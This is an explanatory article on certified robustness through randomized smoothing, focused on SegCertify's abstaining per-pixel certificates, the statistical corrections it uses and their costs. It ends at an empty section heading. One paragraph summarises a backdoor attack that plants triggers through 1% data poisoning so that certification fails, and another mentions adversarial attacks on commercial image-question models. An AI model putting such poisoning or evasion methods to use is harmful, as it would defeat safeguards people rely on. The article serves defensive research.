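# Randomized smoothing for segmentation and discrete inputs: per-component abstention and edit-distance certificates

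## What is randomized smoothing, and what does a certificate promise?

Randomized smoothing makes a machine-learning classifier provably insensitive to small changes in its input. The user runs the model many times on an image, adding fresh random noise each time, and takes the most common label. If that label wins by a large enough margin, a short calculation gives a distance within which no change to the image can alter the result. Researchers first developed the method for classifiers that give one label to each image. Later work extended it to models that label every pixel, and to inputs such as text and program files, where adding such noise makes no sense.

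### Attacks, defences and guarantees

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could change an image classifier's answer more or less at will by altering the picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They used optimization to adjust the pixels in whatever direction raised the network's error, and called the resulting images adversarial examples. The same kind of network is much less sensitive to random noise. They added Gaussian noise (random values drawn from a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits whose pixel values ranged from 0 to 1. The digits became hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

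Larger models have the same weakness. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used techniques about a decade old to attack six commercial models that answer questions about images. Their success rates ranged from 22% to 100%.

Most proposed defences are empirical, meaning that their designers modify a model, attack it with the best methods they know, and report how often the attacks fail. These defences have a poor track record. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven of them obscured the gradient, which an attacker uses to decide how to adjust the pixels, but did not remove the adversarial examples. New attacks that did not need a clean gradient broke six of the seven completely and the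 other partly. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that had similarly been broken.

Some empirical defences have withstood attack. The 2018 tests did not refute the claims made for adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks on itself, and *Contract And Conquer* (2026) still ranks it as the strongest empirical defence. But testing cannot distinguish a defence that works from one that nobody has broken yet. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to rule out every attack, because a single successful one is enough to break the defence.

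A certificate is a guarantee that the classifier's prediction is the same for every input in a stated neighbourhood. It covers any attack that stays within that neighbourhood, including attacks nobody has invented yet. For images, the neighbourhood is usually a ball in the ℓ2 norm, which measures straight-line distance as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The certified radius is the radius of the largest ball for which the guarantee holds.

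Certificates tend to be conservative. In *Double Down on Defense* (2026), a defence certifies eight perceptual hashes (short fingerprints for matching copies of an image) to an average radius of about 0.3, but known attacks often needed much larger changes to succeed. Nobody knows whether a better attack could succeed with changes between these two sizes.

### The Gaussian radius

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier g from an ordinary trained model f, called the base classifier, and a smoothing mechanism that randomly alters inputs. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) defines this mechanism generally, as a map from an input to a probability distribution over altered inputs. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often over that distribution. Although g relies on a neural network, it is not one itself.

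In the best-known version the mechanism adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Two earlier groups had proved guarantees for this version, but smaller ones than the method deserved. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact figure. If f gives the top label to a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half, then g returns that label for every input closer than

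R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A bare majority earns a radius of zero, since Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0. A vote of 84% earns a radius of about σ, and a vote of 97.7% about 2σ. (There is a slightly more general form that uses the runner-up's share as well. The formula above simply assumes that every vote not cast for the winner went to a single rival.)

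Suppose an attacker adds a change δ to the input x. This moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies from x to x + δ. We know only that f gives the top label to a share p of the old cloud, so we need to find the smallest share of the new cloud that any such f could give that label. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about telling two distributions apart, the worst f gives the label to exactly those points whose probability density the shift reduces by the largest factor. For Gaussian noise, these are the points furthest in the direction opposite to δ, and they fill a half-space behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For the half-space to hold a share p of the old cloud, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x in the direction of δ.

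As the centre of the cloud moves a distance ‖δ‖ towards the boundary, the label's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). The share reaches one half when the centre reaches the boundary, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p). Every real network does at least as well as this worst case, so no shorter move can change its vote.

The argument assumes nothing about f, so smoothing can be applied to any model that can be run. This generality is the main reason for the method's success. In 2019, exact verification methods, which analyze a network layer by layer or as a system of constraints, could handle only moderate-sized networks.

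Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone cannot justify a larger radius, because for any perturbation beyond that radius, some base classifier with the same p would give a different smoothed label. A given network may still be far more robust than this worst case. They construct a classifier whose smoothed label is the same everywhere but whose certified radius at one input is arbitrarily close to zero, so a small radius is not evidence of weakness. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, describe certificates as sound but not complete.

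### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the user has to estimate it from a sample. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues draws two separate batches of noisy copies. It guesses the top label from a small batch, 100 copies in their experiments, then counts the votes for that guess in a much larger one, usually 100,000 copies. Using a single batch for both steps would bias the count upwards, because the label with the most votes in a batch may have received some of them by chance, and those same votes would be counted in the estimate.

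The procedure then uses the count to compute a Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard lower limit on an unknown probability. The bound is the value of p at which a count this high or higher would occur with probability α, a failure rate the user picks in advance, typically 0.001. The procedure uses this bound in place of p in the formula. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains and returns no label.

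If σ = 0.25 and 990 of 1,000 copies in the second batch agree with the guess, then at α = 0.001 the lower limit on p is about 0.976. Φ⁻¹(0.976) is about 1.98, so R ≈ 0.49. If we knew that p was exactly 0.99, the radius would be 0.58. The certified radius is smaller because the lower limit allows for sampling error. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.49 is enough to change one value by about half its full range, or a thousand values by about 4 brightness levels out of 255 each.

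With 520 votes out of 1,000, the lower limit would be about 0.47 and the procedure would abstain. The label may still be stable. If 52,000 of 100,000 copies agreed, the limit would rise to about 0.515 and the image would get a certificate, though with a radius of only about 0.01. More samples help less when the vote is unanimous. At this noise level, 1,000 unanimous votes give a radius of 0.62, and 100,000 give only 0.95.

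A user who wants a label without a radius needs far fewer runs. Cohen and colleagues provide a test for this case that abstains when the two leading labels are too close to separate. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

### Certified accuracy

The usual score for such a system is its certified accuracy at a radius r: the share of test images that it both labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius. Cohen and colleagues obtained these percentages on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with 100,000 samples per image:

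| Noise σ | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 22 | 14 |

More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers ordinary accuracy, shown in the r = 0 column. The abrupt zeros appear because the certificate relies on a finite sample, and even a unanimous vote of 100,000 samples certifies a radius of only about 3.8σ. The base classifiers here were trained on noisy images. A model trained only on clean images may not recognise anything under this much noise, and then there is no majority to certify.

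On ImageNet, the 2019 system reached 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, and by 2023 the best figure Huang and colleagues cited for that radius was 71%. Methods that verify a network directly have become feasible on ImageNet since 2019, but they still trail smoothing. At a radius of 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues list 41% for the best direct method and 56% for smoothing with a fairly old network. The comparison is rough because the architectures differ. Smoothing also needed 2,000 runs of the model per image, while direct verification needs one.

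### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base classifier is as fragile as before, so running it once on the plain image to save time gives no protection.

The guarantee is also statistical and holds with probability 1 − α over the random draws. With α = 0.001, someone who certifies a thousand images should allow for about one false certificate. Because the probability is over the noise alone, the noise must be drawn fresh for every query and the attacker must not know it beforehand, a condition that Zargarbashi and colleagues state explicitly. Inside the radius, an attacker cannot change the smoothed classifier's true majority, but can push the vote close enough to one half that the sampling procedure often abstains. The user then gets no answer, which for some applications is nearly as bad as a wrong one.

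Finally, a certificate is evidence that a label is stable, but the label may still be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that returns the same label for every input with 75% of the vote, so every input gets a certificate even though most of the labels are wrong. They add that an image an attacker has already altered can also get a certificate. If the attacker changed the image by less than the certified radius of the received image, the original lies within that radius, so the smoothed classifier would have given it the same label. If the change was larger, the certified label may be the one the attacker wanted.

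### Many labels, and inputs that are not numbers

All of this assumes that the model returns one label per input. A segmentation model returns one for each pixel, and *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) shows that the basic procedure fits this case badly. If the whole labelled image counts as a single answer, one pixel whose label keeps changing under the noise is enough to prevent any answer from getting a majority. Certifying each pixel separately avoids this, but the small chances of error add up across pixels. The paper's solution is to let the model abstain on individual pixels.

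The Gaussian result also assumes that the input is a list of numbers of fixed length. A program file is a sequence of bytes, and adding −0.09 to a byte does not give a byte. Attackers also don't keep files at their original length. Huang and colleagues note that insertions and deletions matter in malware, where the straight-line distance between two files of different lengths is undefined.

Sequences need other distances. Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. If each word counts as one position, "the film was not good" and "the film was very good" are at Hamming distance 1. Neither has a Hamming distance to "the film was good", which is one word shorter. Edit distance is the smallest number of allowed edits that turn one sequence into the other. It is called Levenshtein distance when the allowed edits are insertions, deletions and substitutions.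 "The film was good" is at Levenshtein distance 1 from "the film was not good", because deleting "not" takes one edit. Edit distance depends on which edits are allowed. Without substitutions, replacing "not" with "very" takes a deletion and an insertion, so the distance is 2.

Hamming and Levenshtein distance can differ widely even when two sentences have the same length. Dropping the first word of "the film was not good" and adding "today" at the end gives "film was not good today". Every position now holds a different word, so the Hamming distance is 5, while the Levenshtein distance is only 2. A certificate for a small Hamming distance therefore covers an attacker who replaces a few words, but not one who inserts a single word at the front.

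Smoothing can use noise other than Gaussian, because the argument for the radius used only the fact that the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap heavily. Any mechanism that does this for inputs a few edits apart also works. Huang and colleagues, for example, delete elements at random.

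## How can a million pixel labels be certified at once?

Each photograph in Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street scenes, has 1024 by 2048 pixels and so needs about 2.1 million labels, such as road, car or pedestrian. SegCertify, a method by Fischer and colleagues, certifies these labels together. It uses the same Gaussian noise and radius formula as single-label smoothing, and adds a rule for leaving out unstable pixels and a way to keep the total chance of error small over millions of statistical tests.

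### Two direct routes that fail

One way to reuse the single-label procedure is to treat the whole label map as one class. More than half of the noisy copies then have to agree at every pixel, which rarely happens. If each pixel's label changed independently in one noisy copy out of a million, only about 12% of the copies of a Cityscapes image would produce the most common map. Real pixels tend to change in groups, which helps a little, but pixels near the edges of objects change far more often than once in a million copies.

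The other way is to certify each pixel separately and report the smallest radius. This needs no extra runs of the model, because every run labels all the pixels. But with σ = 0.25, a single pixel that gets its top label in 51% of the noisy copies reduces the whole image's radius to 0.006. If the vote at even one pixel is too close to determine the top label, the image gets no certificate.

The chances of error add up too. Testing each pixel at level α = 0.001 could produce about 2,100 false certificates in an image of 2.1 million pixels. To keep the chance of even one false certificate below α, the user can test each pixel at the stricter level α/N, where N is the number of pixels. Close votes then require more noisy copies. For an even chance of certifying the 51% pixel, the user needs about 24,000 copies at level 0.001 and about 94,000 at level α/N.

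### A model that may abstain

Fischer and colleagues drop the requirement that every pixel get a label. They choose a threshold τ, which is at least one half and less than one. Let cᵢ be the label that the base classifier gives pixel i most often under the noise, and let pᵢ be the share of noisy copies in which it does so. The new model g returns

gᵢ(x) = cᵢ if pᵢ > τ, and abstains on pixel i otherwise.

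All the labelled pixels share one certified radius,

R = σΦ⁻¹(τ).

The proof applies the single-label result to one pixel at a time. A labelled pixel has pᵢ > τ, so by the formula of Cohen and colleagues its majority label stays the same within a radius of σΦ⁻¹(pᵢ), which is more than R. So no change to the image smaller than R can alter the majority label of any labelled pixel, however the attacker spreads the change over the image. An unstable pixel now goes unlabelled without affecting the labels of the others.

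Raising the threshold τ increases the certified radius but makes the model abstain on more pixels. At σ = 0.25, a threshold of 0.75 gives a radius of 0.17 and a threshold of 0.95 gives 0.41. At τ = 0.5, the model abstains only where no label has a majority, but the radius is zero. A common threshold also understates the robustness of some pixels, since a pixel with 99.9% of the vote gets the same radius as one that barely passes. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) describes the fixed threshold as a more conservative definition of smoothing, adopted to make a whole-image guarantee possible.

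### The algorithm

SegCertify estimates the shares pᵢ by sampling:

1. Draw a small batch of noisy copies of the image (10 in the image experiments), run the base classifier on each, and take the most common label at each pixel as the guess for that pixel.
2. Draw a new batch of n copies, and count how many votes each pixel's guess receives.
3. For each pixel, compute a p-value: the probability of at least that many votes if the guess had a true share of exactly τ.
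4. Pass all N p-values to a correction for multiple tests, which selects the pixels whose p-values are small enough.
5. Return the guess at the selected pixels, abstain at the others, and report the radius R.

Step 3 is a one-sided binomial test of the null hypothesis that the guessed label's share is τ or less, in which case the model should abstain. With 100 copies and τ = 0.75, a count of 80 votes has a p-value of about 0.15, so it is weak evidence that the share exceeds 0.75. A count of 89 has a p-value of about 0.0004, which would be convincing if there were only one pixel to test.

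A wrong guess in step 1 does not invalidate the guarantee. Only the top label can have a share above one half, so a wrongly guessed label has a share below τ and the null hypothesis is true. The algorithm then usually abstains on a pixel it could have labelled.

SegCertify has no equivalent of the faster single-label test that returns a label without a radius, because SegCertify must establish that pᵢ exceeds τ before returning any label. A user who needs faster results can only use a smaller n or accept a larger α.

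Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, object that running a large model repeatedly is slow and that computing statistics for each pixel adds further delay. With 100 copies, a pixel can receive only 101 different vote counts, so a program can avoid most of the second delay by computing 101 p-values once and looking them up.

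In steps 3 to 5, only the formula for R depends on the noise being Gaussian. Fischer and colleagues point out that any smoothing mechanism works if a theorem converts the top label's share into a radius.

### Correcting for two million tests

A false positive here means returning a label at a pixel where the model should have abstained. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive anywhere in the image, and SegCertify keeps it at or below α.

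The Bonferroni correction accepts a pixel only if its p-value is at most α/N. The chance of any false positive is then at most the sum of the pixels' separate chances, N × α/N = α. For a Cityscapes image with α = 0.001, the cut-off is about 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. With 100 copies and τ = 0.75, a pixel needs 98 votes to pass, compared with 89 if it were the only pixel tested.

Holm's correction is slightly less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/N, the second with α/(N − 1), the third with α/(N − 2) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its cut-off. The chance of any error is still at most α. Suppose the model should abstain on m of the pixels. When the procedure reaches the first of these, it has accepted at most N − m others, so the cut-off is at most α/m. The chance that any of the m pixels has a p-value that small is at most m × α/m = α.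 If none does, the procedure stops without accepting any of them, so it makes no error.

Neither argument requires the tests to be independent, which matters because all the pixels share the same noisy copies and neighbouring pixels tend to change label together. *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate* (Lehmann and Romano, 2005) gives the proofs for both corrections under any form of dependence.

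In the example with 100 copies, 97 votes are enough under Holm's correction once about 77% of the pixels have passed, and 96 votes are enough once about 97% have. The gain over Bonferroni is therefore small when most pixels are either very stable or clearly unstable. Fischer and colleagues found that switching from Holm to Bonferroni raised the share of abstaining pixels on Cityscapes by at most 0.3 percentage points for models run at a single image scale, and by 1.7 points for a model that averages over several scales. They recommend Holm's correction in most cases because it takes almost no time.

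Some users may be willing to accept a few false positives. Lehmann and Romano show how to limit the probability of k or more false positives to α by using a cut-off of kα/N instead of α/N. The expected number of false positives is then at most kα, so by Markov's inequality the probability of k or more is at most α. They also give a version that works through the sorted p-values as Holm's method does, and prove that its cut-offs from the kth onwards cannot be loosened without further assumptions about how the tests depend on each other.

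For an image of 2.1 million pixels, tolerating errors at one pixel in a thousand raises the cut-off from 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 10⁻⁶. In simulations with a million components, Fischer and colleagues found that tolerating even a single error greatly increased the number certified. But the guarantee becomes harder to use, because one pixel in a thousand is about 2,100 pixels, enough to cover a 46 by 46 patch, and the user does not know which labels are false.

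### How many noisy copies an image needs

Even a perfectly stable pixel needs a minimum number of votes. If all n copies agree, the p-value is τⁿ, the probability that a label with a share of exactly τ wins n times in a row. It has to fall to α/N or below, so

n ≥ ln(N/α) / ln(1/τ).

For α = 0.001, this gives the following minimum numbers of copies:

| Threshold τ | Radius at σ = 0.25 | One pixel | 1024 × 2048 pixels | 1024 × 2048 pixels, 0.1% errors tolerated |
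|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 25 | 75 | 49 |
| 0.95 | 0.41 | 135 | 419 | 270 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 688 | 2,136 | 1,375 |

Certifying two million pixels takes only about three times as many copies as certifying one, because a stable pixel's p-value shrinks exponentially with the number of copies n, while the cut-off shrinks only as 1/N for N pixels. Doubling the number of pixels adds about 14 copies at τ = 0.95 and two or three at τ = 0.75. Raising the threshold adds far more, because each vote is weaker evidence when even a label just short of the threshold would win nearly every time.

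Holm's correction does not lower these minimums, because its first comparison uses the same cut-off as Bonferroni's. If the most stable pixel fails that comparison, the procedure certifies no pixels.

Fischer and colleagues report that on Cityscapes, with n = 300, certified accuracy fell gradually as they raised τ to 0.92, then dropped abruptly. The formula explains the drop. At τ = 0.92, a pixel can still be certified with one dissenting vote out of 300, but at 0.93 the votes must be unanimous. Above about 0.931, even unanimous votes are not enough, so no pixel can be certified.

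These minimums assume that a pixel's votes are unanimous, and real votes usually aren't. Fischer and colleagues used 500 copies in their experiments at τ = 0.95, where the minimum is 419. Under Bonferroni, a pixel still fails if two of its 500 votes dissent.

### Why a pixel gets no label

SegCertify can abstain for two reasons, and its output looks the same in both cases. The top label's share may be τ or less, in which case the model abstains by design. Or the share may be above τ but the sample did not establish it, which can happen if the first batch produced a wrong guess or the second batch held too few copies.

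Abstentions caused by too few noisy copies can be very common. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and a pixel's top label has a true share of 90%. With 100 copies and the Bonferroni cut-off, the label needs 98 votes, and it has a 0.2% chance of getting them. With 1,000 copies, it needs only about 83% of the votes, and the pixel passes almost every time. More copies don't help a pixel whose true share is 70%, because that is below the threshold.

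Fischer and colleagues tested how often this happens in a simulation with 100 components and two possible labels. They replaced the neural network with a base classifier that labelled each of 99 components correctly with probability 1 − γ and one bad component correctly with probability 1 − 5γ. They varied γ from 0 to 0.1 and used 100 copies in each batch, τ = 0.75 and α = 0.001.

Treating all the labels as one class failed almost at once, as expected, since only 35% of the copies have every label right at γ = 0.01. Certifying each component and taking the smallest radius worked until the bad component could no longer be shown to have a majority, which should happen at a γ of about 0.056. Beyond that point, the bad component left all 100 components without a certificate. SegCertify certified components throughout the range, but fewer as γ grew.

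The settings Fischer and colleagues used suggest that this decline comes mainly from the second batch, though they attribute it mainly to wrong guesses from the first. A good component is right at least 90% of the time, so its chance of losing the first batch's vote of 100 copies is less than one in 10²⁰. But to pass the test under Bonferroni, it needs 93 of the 100 votes in the second batch, which it gets 87% of the time at γ = 0.05 and 21% of the time at γ = 0.1. When they repeated the experiment with 1,000 copies in both batches, SegCertify certified nearly every component it should have. That run could not separate the two explanations, because it enlarged both batches together. When the total number of copies is limited, extra copies should usually go to the second batch.

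If the model abstains by design, changing n won't help. Lowering τ does, but it also shrinks the radius. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) found in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* that unstable pixels often alternate between related labels. When a pixel's votes are split between car and truck, their method tests the label "vehicle" instead and can often certify it. The method uses only the first batch to choose how coarse a label to test, so the second batch remains a fair test.

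*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) replaces the common threshold with a separate lower bound on each pixel's share, using the Clopper–Pearson bound from single-label smoothing. It abstains only if that bound is one half or less. If each bound has a failure probability of α/N, they all hold together with probability at least 1 − α. With 100 copies, 81 votes are then enough for a label with some positive radius. A unanimous pixel gets a radius of about 0.22 at σ = 0.25, compared with 0.17 under a threshold of 0.75. The user can also pick τ after seeing the votes, which is not safe with Holm's correction. A common threshold still gives one plain statement about the image, and the paper accepts that it is sensible when the least robust pixel is the main concern.

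The paper also proposes tightening these bounds with Holm's method, which uses failure probabilities α/N, α/(N − 1) and so on, up to α for the pixel with the fewest votes, but this does not keep the total error at α. Suppose an image has two pixels, whose top labels have shares of 99% and 60%. The second pixel almost always has fewer votes, so its bound fails with probability close to α, and the first pixel's bound fails with probability close to α/2. The chance that at least one fails is about 1.5α. Holm's argument applies to hypotheses fixed in advance, but here the votes determine which hypotheses the procedure tests. The Bonferroni version avoids this problem, and its bounds are only slightly looser.

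### What an attacker can do to abstentions

The certificate protects the majority label of each certified pixel. Theorem 5.1 of Fischer and colleagues is slightly stronger and, as worded, false. They claim that the abstaining model itself gives the same output at x and at x + δ, for every pixel labelled at x and every change δ of size up to R.

The proof relies on the single-label theorem, which guarantees that the top label's share stays above one half. The abstaining model returns a label only if that label's share is above τ. In the single-label worst case, a change δ lowers the share from pᵢ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) − ‖δ‖/σ).

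Suppose τ = 0.75 and a pixel's top label has a share of 76%. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is 0.17. At the edge of that radius the share can fall to 51%, which is still a majority but is below the threshold, so the model abstains. A change of just 0.008 can bring the share down to the threshold. The half-space classifier that made the single-label radius exact is a counterexample to the theorem.

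The model is guaranteed to still label a pixel at the edge of the radius only if Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) is more than twice Φ⁻¹(τ). This requires a share pᵢ above about 0.911 at τ = 0.75 and above 0.9995 at τ = 0.95.

If the model labels a pixel in an image x, that label keeps its majority for every image within R of x, so no other label can exceed τ there. Two images within R of each other therefore never get different labels at a pixel that the model labels in both. For example, a perturbation within R may make the model abstain on a pixel it had labeled "pedestrian", but it cannot make the model label that pixel "road".

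This weaker guarantee extends to 2R. If a label's share at x is above τ, then by the same worst-case formula it stays above 1 − τ at any distance up to 2R. All the other labels together then have a share below τ, so the model cannot return any of them. At τ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, the model cannot return a different label within a distance of 0.34, although the majority label is guaranteed to stay the same only within 0.17.

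How much the error matters depends on how the certificate is used. It matters little to someone who runs SegCertify on a possibly altered image. If the alteration was within R, then with probability at least 1 − α, every label returned is also the majority label of the original. The error matters more for benchmark scores, because researchers compute them on clean images. The share of pixels that are both certified and correct on those images is a lower bound on the accuracy of a plain majority vote under attack. The abstaining model may label fewer pixels than that on an altered image.

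Sampling makes the attacker's task even easier. With 100 copies and τ = 0.75, a pixel whose label has a 99% share gets the required 98 votes about 92% of the time. A worst-case change of size R reduces the share to about 95%, which is still far above the threshold, but the chance of getting 98 votes falls to 12%. The user can fix this by using more copies, unless the true share is below τ. It is harder to determine how many pixels an attacker could affect at once, because the worst direction for one pixel is generally not the worst for another. Bounding the total requires certificates that share one attack budget across all pixels.

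For the single-label case, Cohen and colleagues suggested certifying a smaller radius where the winning label keeps a set lead over its rivals. Later work on segmentation has repeated Theorem 5.1 without noting the problem. Anani and colleagues' 2024 paper restates the theorem as a guarantee that the output will not change. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) does the same when applying the method to maps of the pixels that most influenced a classifier's decision. There, too, an attacker may be able to remove pixels from the certified map but cannot swap "important" for "unimportant".

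Causing abstentions can itself be an attacker's goal. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, note that every system that abstains needs a fallback, such as a human operator or a slower method, and that an attacker can try to overload it. They planted hidden triggers in models during training, which made certification fail whenever the trigger appeared in an image. Poisoning 1% of the training data reduced certified robustness by up to 95 percentage points. Their experiments used certifiers that bound a network's outputs layer by layer, so the figures do not carry over to SegCertify. The attack on abstentions within the radius is weaker, but it needs no access to the training data.

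A user can make the theorem true as written by testing each pixel against a stricter threshold, 0.911 instead of 0.75, while keeping the radius for 0.75. The exact model would then label every pixel that passes, throughout that radius. On a Cityscapes image, this raises the minimum number of copies from 75 to 232 at τ = 0.75, and from 419 to about 43,000 at τ = 0.95.

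## How much of a real image can be certified, and at what cost?

With SegCertify, a model can correctly label nearly nine in ten pixels of a street scene and certify those labels, but only against changes far too small to see. Each image takes over a minute. Results are much worse on more varied photographs and on three-dimensional shapes.

### Results on two photograph collections

Fischer and colleagues tested SegCertify on 100 images from Cityscapes, which has 19 classes, and 100 from Pascal Context, which has more varied scenes and 59 classes. Their base classifier was HrNetV2, a convolutional network they trained on images with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25. The network can segment a shrunken copy of an image and enlarge the result, so they ran it at several scales but always certified the labels at full size.

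They report two scores. One is pixel accuracy, the share of all pixels that get the correct label. An abstention does not count as correct, so it lowers the accuracy only if the model would otherwise have labelled the pixel correctly.

The other score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), gives more weight to small objects. For each class, it divides the number of pixels that both the model and the human annotators assign to the class by the number that either assigns to it. Averaging over classes gives a rare class such as "rider" the same weight as "road". Abstaining on part of a car lowers the score for "car", just as a mistake would, but a mistake also lowers the score of the class the model wrongly chose. A model can therefore raise its mIoU by abstaining where it would have been wrong.

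At half scale, the results were:

| Model | Radius | Cityscapes: accuracy | mIoU | Abstained | Pascal Context: accuracy | mIoU | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary HrNetV2 | none | 96% | 0.76 | 0% | 74% | 0.38 | 0% |
| Trained on noise, no smoothing | none | 89% | 0.51 | 0% | 47% | 0.13 | 0% |
| SegCertify, σ = 0.25, τ = 0.75 | 0.17 | 88% | 0.54 | 6% | 48% | 0.16 | 9% |
| SegCertify, σ = 0.50, τ = 0.75 | 0.34 | 86% | 0.54 | 10% | 36% | 0.10 | 21% |
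| SegCertify, σ = 0.25, τ = 0.95 | 0.41 | 86% | 0.52 | 9% | 45% | 0.19 | 21% |
| SegCertify, σ = 0.50, τ = 0.95 | 0.82 | 82% | 0.49 | 16% | 30% | 0.09 | 44% |

Certification itself reduces performance little at the smallest radius. On Cityscapes, accuracy drops by one point and mIoU rises, because the model abstains mostly where it would have been wrong or on areas excluded from the benchmark's scoring, such as the bonnet of the camera car. Training on noise reduces performance far more, lowering mIoU on Cityscapes from 0.76 to 0.51 before any certification, and accuracy on Pascal Context from 74% to 47%.

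A user who wants a larger radius can add noise or raise the threshold. On Pascal Context, raising the threshold to 0.95 gives a larger radius than doubling the noise, and accuracy is nine points higher. But the higher threshold needs 500 noisy copies instead of 100 and takes two to three times as long.

Image scale matters most when the noise is heavier than in training. With σ = 0.5 and τ = 0.75, accuracy on Cityscapes is 86% at half scale but 34% at full scale. Fischer and colleagues attribute the difference to shrinking the image, which removes some of the noise. If each pixel of the smaller image averages four original pixels, the noise's standard deviation halves to 0.25, the level used in training.

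On one consumer graphics card, the network segmented a Cityscapes image in 0.4 seconds at half scale. SegCertify took 76 seconds to certify it with 100 noisy copies and 229 seconds with 500. Computing the p-values took about 30 of the 76 seconds, and a lookup table would save nearly all of that time. The smaller Pascal Context images took 16 seconds. A version that averaged the network's output over several scales took 17 minutes per Cityscapes image and was no more accurate.

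### The size of the radius

A Cityscapes photograph has about 6.3 million values, three for each pixel, and Fischer and colleagues scale each value from 0 to 1. If an attacker spreads a change of size 0.17, the certified radius, evenly over all of them, each value moves by about 0.02 of one brightness level out of 255. If the attacker puts the whole change into one colour channel of one pixel, that value moves by 43 levels. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so an attacker who has to save the altered picture in such a file can change at most about 1,850 values within that radius. Making the whole picture one level brighter is a change of size 9.8, 58 times the certified radius.

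Fischer and colleagues attacked an ordinary HrNetV2 with a change of at most 0.16 to a street scene, which was enough to make the resulting label map very different from the true one. They picked this example by hand, so it does not show how often such attacks succeed. SegCertify certified most of the same scene at a radius of 0.17.

The radius of 0.82 in the last row of the table is the largest they report for Cityscapes. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image, would still change each value by less than a tenth of a brightness level.

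### Which pixels the model leaves out

SegCertify abstains more often on rarer classes. Anani and colleagues ran it at full scale on 200 Cityscapes images, with the same network and a radius of 0.17. It abstained on 7% of all pixels, but the abstention rate averaged over classes was 21%. Certified accuracy was 89% over all pixels and 65% averaged over classes. The figures over all pixels are better because large, common classes such as road outweigh the rarer ones, where results are much poorer.

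Anani and colleagues also measured abstention separately for pixels near the edges of objects. In their first 100 images, SegCertify abstained on 19% of these pixels and 5% of the rest. Small or thin objects, which may matter most for a driving system, consist mostly of edge pixels, so SegCertify probably abstains on a large share of their pixels.

SegCertify performs worse in bad weather. The same group tested the network, without retraining it, on ACDC, a dataset of street scenes in snow, rain, fog and darkness. SegCertify abstained on 21% of pixels, and its certified accuracy was 67%.

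### Point clouds

Fischer and colleagues also certified part labels for three-dimensional shapes from ShapeNet, a collection of computer models of objects. Each input is a set of 2,048 points on an object's surface, and the network labels each point with the part of the object it belongs to. With σ = 0.25, τ = 0.75 and 1,000 noisy copies, the smoothed classifier gave certified and correct labels to 62% of points and abstained on 32%. The base classifier without smoothing labeled 81% of points correctly. Raising τ to 0.99 increased abstentions to 78%, even with 10,000 copies.

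Points are harder to certify than pixels because the noise moves them. Noise on a photograph changes a pixel's colour but not its position, so its correct label stays the same, whereas a point that moves may land on a part of the object with a different correct label. Fischer and colleagues scaled every object so that its furthest point lies at distance 1 from the centre. Noise with σ = 0.25 on each of the three coordinates then moves a point by about 0.43, nearly half that distance.

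When the network also received the direction the surface faces at each point, accuracy rose to 78% and abstentions fell to 16%. But Fischer and colleagues added no noise to these directions, so the certificate holds only if an attacker moves points without changing the directions.

Another experiment used random rotations instead of noise on the coordinates. The model labeled 69% of points correctly, with a stated certificate for rotations of up to about 5 degrees. The underlying theorem requires that two rotations in a row equal a single rotation by the sum of their angles. This is true for rotations about one axis but generally not for rotations about three, so the theorem does not strictly cover the experiment.

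### Removing the noise before segmenting

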